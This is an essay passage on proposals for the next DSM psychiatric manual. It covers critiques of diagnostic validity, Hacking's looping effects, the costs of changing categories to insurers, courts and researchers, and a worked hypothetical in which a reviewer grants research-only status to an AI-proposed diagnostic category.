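Nassir Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo object to the whole approach in *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (Psychiatric Times, 2026). They argue that biomarkers and social context can't fix diagnoses that may not be real. They count 14 valid diagnoses in the research criteria that preceded DSM-III and 292 diagnoses in DSM-III itself, and conclude that the other 278 were invented. They suggest ranking diagnoses by the strength of their evidence, replacing the DSM with new research criteria, or abolishing it and letting doctors rely on textbooks and ICD codes.

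In *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, the committee (Oquendo and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the concern about validity is legitimate but says that nobody has a solution ready to adopt and that clinicians need something to work with in the meantime. That is a good reason to keep a manual, but it doesn't help decide which of the current diagnoses should stay. Ghaemi and Ruffalo's standard is agreement among symptoms, genetics, course of illness and biological markers. These can conflict, as Kendler found, so even ranking the diagnoses would require someone to decide how much each kind of evidence should count.

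Aftab's proposal is more modest and would be easier to carry out. The manual would summarize the evidence for each diagnosis and explain where each threshold came from. Readers of the current manual can't tell that schizophrenia has far more research behind it than disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a diagnosis for severely irritable children. Aftab also criticizes the committee for leaving out personality traits and other psychological factors and would put HiTOP in an appendix.

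In January, WBHM (2026) reported that the American Psychiatric Association had no strict timeline for the next manual. In Nautilus' *I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), a researcher who served on the committee until August expected publication "in the coming years" and wrote that Alzheimer's disease was still the only condition in the field with valid biomarkers. The biomarker group will next decide what evidence a candidate biomarker needs before the manual lists it. Committee members explain in the Association's *Mental Health Pathfinders* podcast that a separate committee continues to review changes to DSM-5-TR. A proposal submitted today would therefore go to that committee.

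The Association can later adopt ideas it once turned down. Eduard Vieta, who worked on DSM-5, told Science Media Centre Spain that the new manual will include many changes that were proposed in 2007 and 2008 but then left out or only partly included.

### How a diagnosis changes the people who receive it

Adopting a category can also change the evidence about it. People who learn that a diagnosis applies to them may see themselves differently, pay attention to different symptoms and behave in new ways. Doctors, families and support groups may treat them differently too. Experts may then have to revise their description of the category because the people in it have changed. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a "looping effect".

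Hacking's main example was multiple personality disorder. Psychiatrists reported very few cases before 1970 but diagnosed thousands in the 1980s, after popular books and films spread the idea. Better recognition could explain the rise in cases, but it explains less well why the typical patient went from two or three personalities to more than a dozen. Looping does not prove that an illness is imaginary, though. Hacking allowed that a condition such as autism could have a fixed biological cause even if the diagnosis changed how people lived with it.

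Veldmeijer and van Os (2026), in *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*, describe a DSM diagnosis as a potential "identity intervention", drawing on Veldmeijer's experience as a patient and van Os's as a psychiatrist. The idea is plausible, but two people's experiences can't establish how often a diagnosis affects identity or how strongly.

Group A could loop, meaning that the label could change the patients it describes. Patients told that they have "the sleep type" may watch their sleep more closely and report more problems with it. If 180 of 200 patients then stayed in the same group from one week to the next, instead of 160, kappa would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 without any change in their illness. Patients told that drug 1 suits their type may also expect more from it and feel better as a result.

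Doctors' habits can produce misleading evidence too. In a hypothetical case, 45% of patients recover on either drug, whatever their group. After adopting the category, psychiatrists give drug 1 to 900 of 1,000 patients in group A and drug 2 to the other 100. Of the 450 who recover, 405 will have taken drug 1. An agent that counted recoveries without comparing rates would conclude that group A does best on drug 1. Psychiatrists would also write articles about their success with group A. A later language model trained on those articles might propose the category again, and its proposal would appear to be independent.

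A reviewer can measure part of this effect with a trial that randomly assigns both which drug patients take and whether they learn their group. If drug 1's extra advantage in group A is 15 points among patients who know their group and 5 points among those who don't, about 10 of those 15 points come from patients knowing their group. The clinicians who rate recovery should not know the patients' groups. This design would not detect slower changes, such as the growth of support groups or advertising, so the reviewer should also keep a set of answers and outcomes from before anyone had heard of the category.

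### What a change costs

A new category has to improve on the old one enough to justify the disruption. In the United States, doctors bill with ICD codes, but Oquendo and colleagues note that insurers also use the DSM's criteria to decide what to pay for. When the Association removed Rett syndrome from the DSM after researchers had found its genetic cause, some insurers stopped covering treatment for its psychiatric symptoms. The change arguably reflected scientific progress, but some patients lost care even though they were no less ill.

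Courts also rely on the manual. In 2014 the US Supreme Court drew on DSM-5 when it ruled that Florida could not use a strict IQ cut-off of 70 to rule out intellectual disability in prisoners facing execution. Psychiatrists may revise a definition to improve treatment without intending to affect criminal trials, so whoever proposes a category should state whether it is fit for use in court. The claim sheets for A, B and C excluded use by courts and insurers, but it is hard to stop either from using a published category.

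Researchers lose continuity when definitions change. If a clinic diagnoses depression in 20% of its patients under the old rule and 26% under the new one, the increase may not reflect any change in their health. Researchers can account for this by applying both rules to the same patients for a year, but frequent updates make that harder. Oquendo and colleagues expect updates about once a year, so a ten-year study could span ten versions of a diagnosis. A therapist quoted in MDLinx's *The DSM is getting a makeover* raises a similar problem with patients' histories. A diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome from 1999 clearly predates its absorption into autism spectrum disorder, but if criteria changed in the middle of a year, clinicians would have to check which version a colleague had used. Recording the version next to each diagnosis would solve much of this problem.

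Stigma depends heavily on the label. Few people would mind hearing that their depression involves a lot of sleep trouble, but a teenager might be badly frightened by a diagnosis with "psychosis" in its name. A label can also bring relief or access to care, so the reviewer should ask patients about the harms and the benefits.

### Four levels of adoption

Adoption can be partial. The DSM already lists conditions for further study, and a committee reviewing AI proposals could add a level between that listing and full adoption, in which some clinics use a category for a limited time.

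| Decision | Evidence that suits it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The groups don't reappear in new patients, or an existing diagnosis or score does the same job | New data that answer the reason for rejection |
| Research use only | Patients can be placed in the category fairly reliably, but its benefit is unproven | A successful trial moves it up; a failed trial, or no trial by an agreed date, ends it |
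| Trial use with an end date | A randomized trial shows a benefit over existing diagnoses and scores, but rare harms and results in ordinary clinics are unknown | The benefit disappears, patients lose insurance cover, or the end date passes without a vote to renew |
| Full adoption | Independent teams confirm the benefit in ordinary clinics, clinicians can apply a fixed rule, and insurers and courts have had time to prepare | Later trials find no benefit, or a simpler competitor does as well |

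An end date matters because removing a category takes work that few people have a reason to do. Appelbaum and colleagues were unsure whether any coalition of researchers would gather the data needed to delete an outdated diagnosis. If a category expires unless renewed, its supporters have to produce the evidence for keeping it.

A category should also need somewhat less benefit to stay in the manual than to enter it. If a committee adopted a category when it brought at least five extra recoveries per 100 patients and withdrew it when it brought fewer, chance differences between studies could move it in and out of the manual every few years. Withdrawing it only below two would prevent most of this, but would sometimes keep a category that helps very little. If there is evidence that a category causes serious harm, the committee should withdraw it at once.

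### The decision on group A

The reviewer approves group A for research use only. Its kappa of 0.60 is good enough for a study, but the case for clinical use is much weaker, because the difference between the drugs is no longer statistically significant, and nobody has yet compared the group with a continuous sleep score or ruled out sleep apnea.

Even if the gap were real, choosing by category would be only slightly better than giving everyone drug 1. Patients outside group A did equally well on either drug, so the only gain would be fewer side effects. Suppose drug 1 causes troublesome weight gain in 10% of patients and drug 2 in 5%. Among 1,000 new patients, half of them in group A, choosing by category would spare 25 people the weight gain.

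Adopting the category could also prevent some patients from recovering. The trial gave each drug to only 100 patients outside group A, so its estimate of the difference between the drugs for these patients has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If drug 1 were really 14 points better for them, giving drug 2 to 500 of them would mean 70 fewer recoveries. The 1,350-patient trial would reduce the margin to about 7 points, or 37 recoveries among those 500 patients. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 4,100 patients outside group A. Most trials couldn't recruit that many, but it would be possible if many clinics took part in trial use and kept assigning drugs at random.

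The reviewer therefore decides in advance what will follow from the 1,350-patient trial, in which neither the patients nor the psychiatrists treating them will know who is in group A:

- If the gap between the drugs is not statistically significant, the reviewer rejects the category. A trial this size can still miss a real gap, so the agent may return with new data.
- If the gap is significant but the continuous sleep score predicts response at least as well, the reviewer drops the category, and the agent submits a new claim sheet for the score.
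- If the gap is significant and the category predicts response better than the score, 20 clinics may use it for three years, while chance continues to decide which drug patients outside group A receive.

None of these results leads directly to full adoption. None would satisfy the experts on the Research Domain Criteria either, but research use does not require everyone to agree that the category is valid. The approval lapses if nobody starts the trial within two years.
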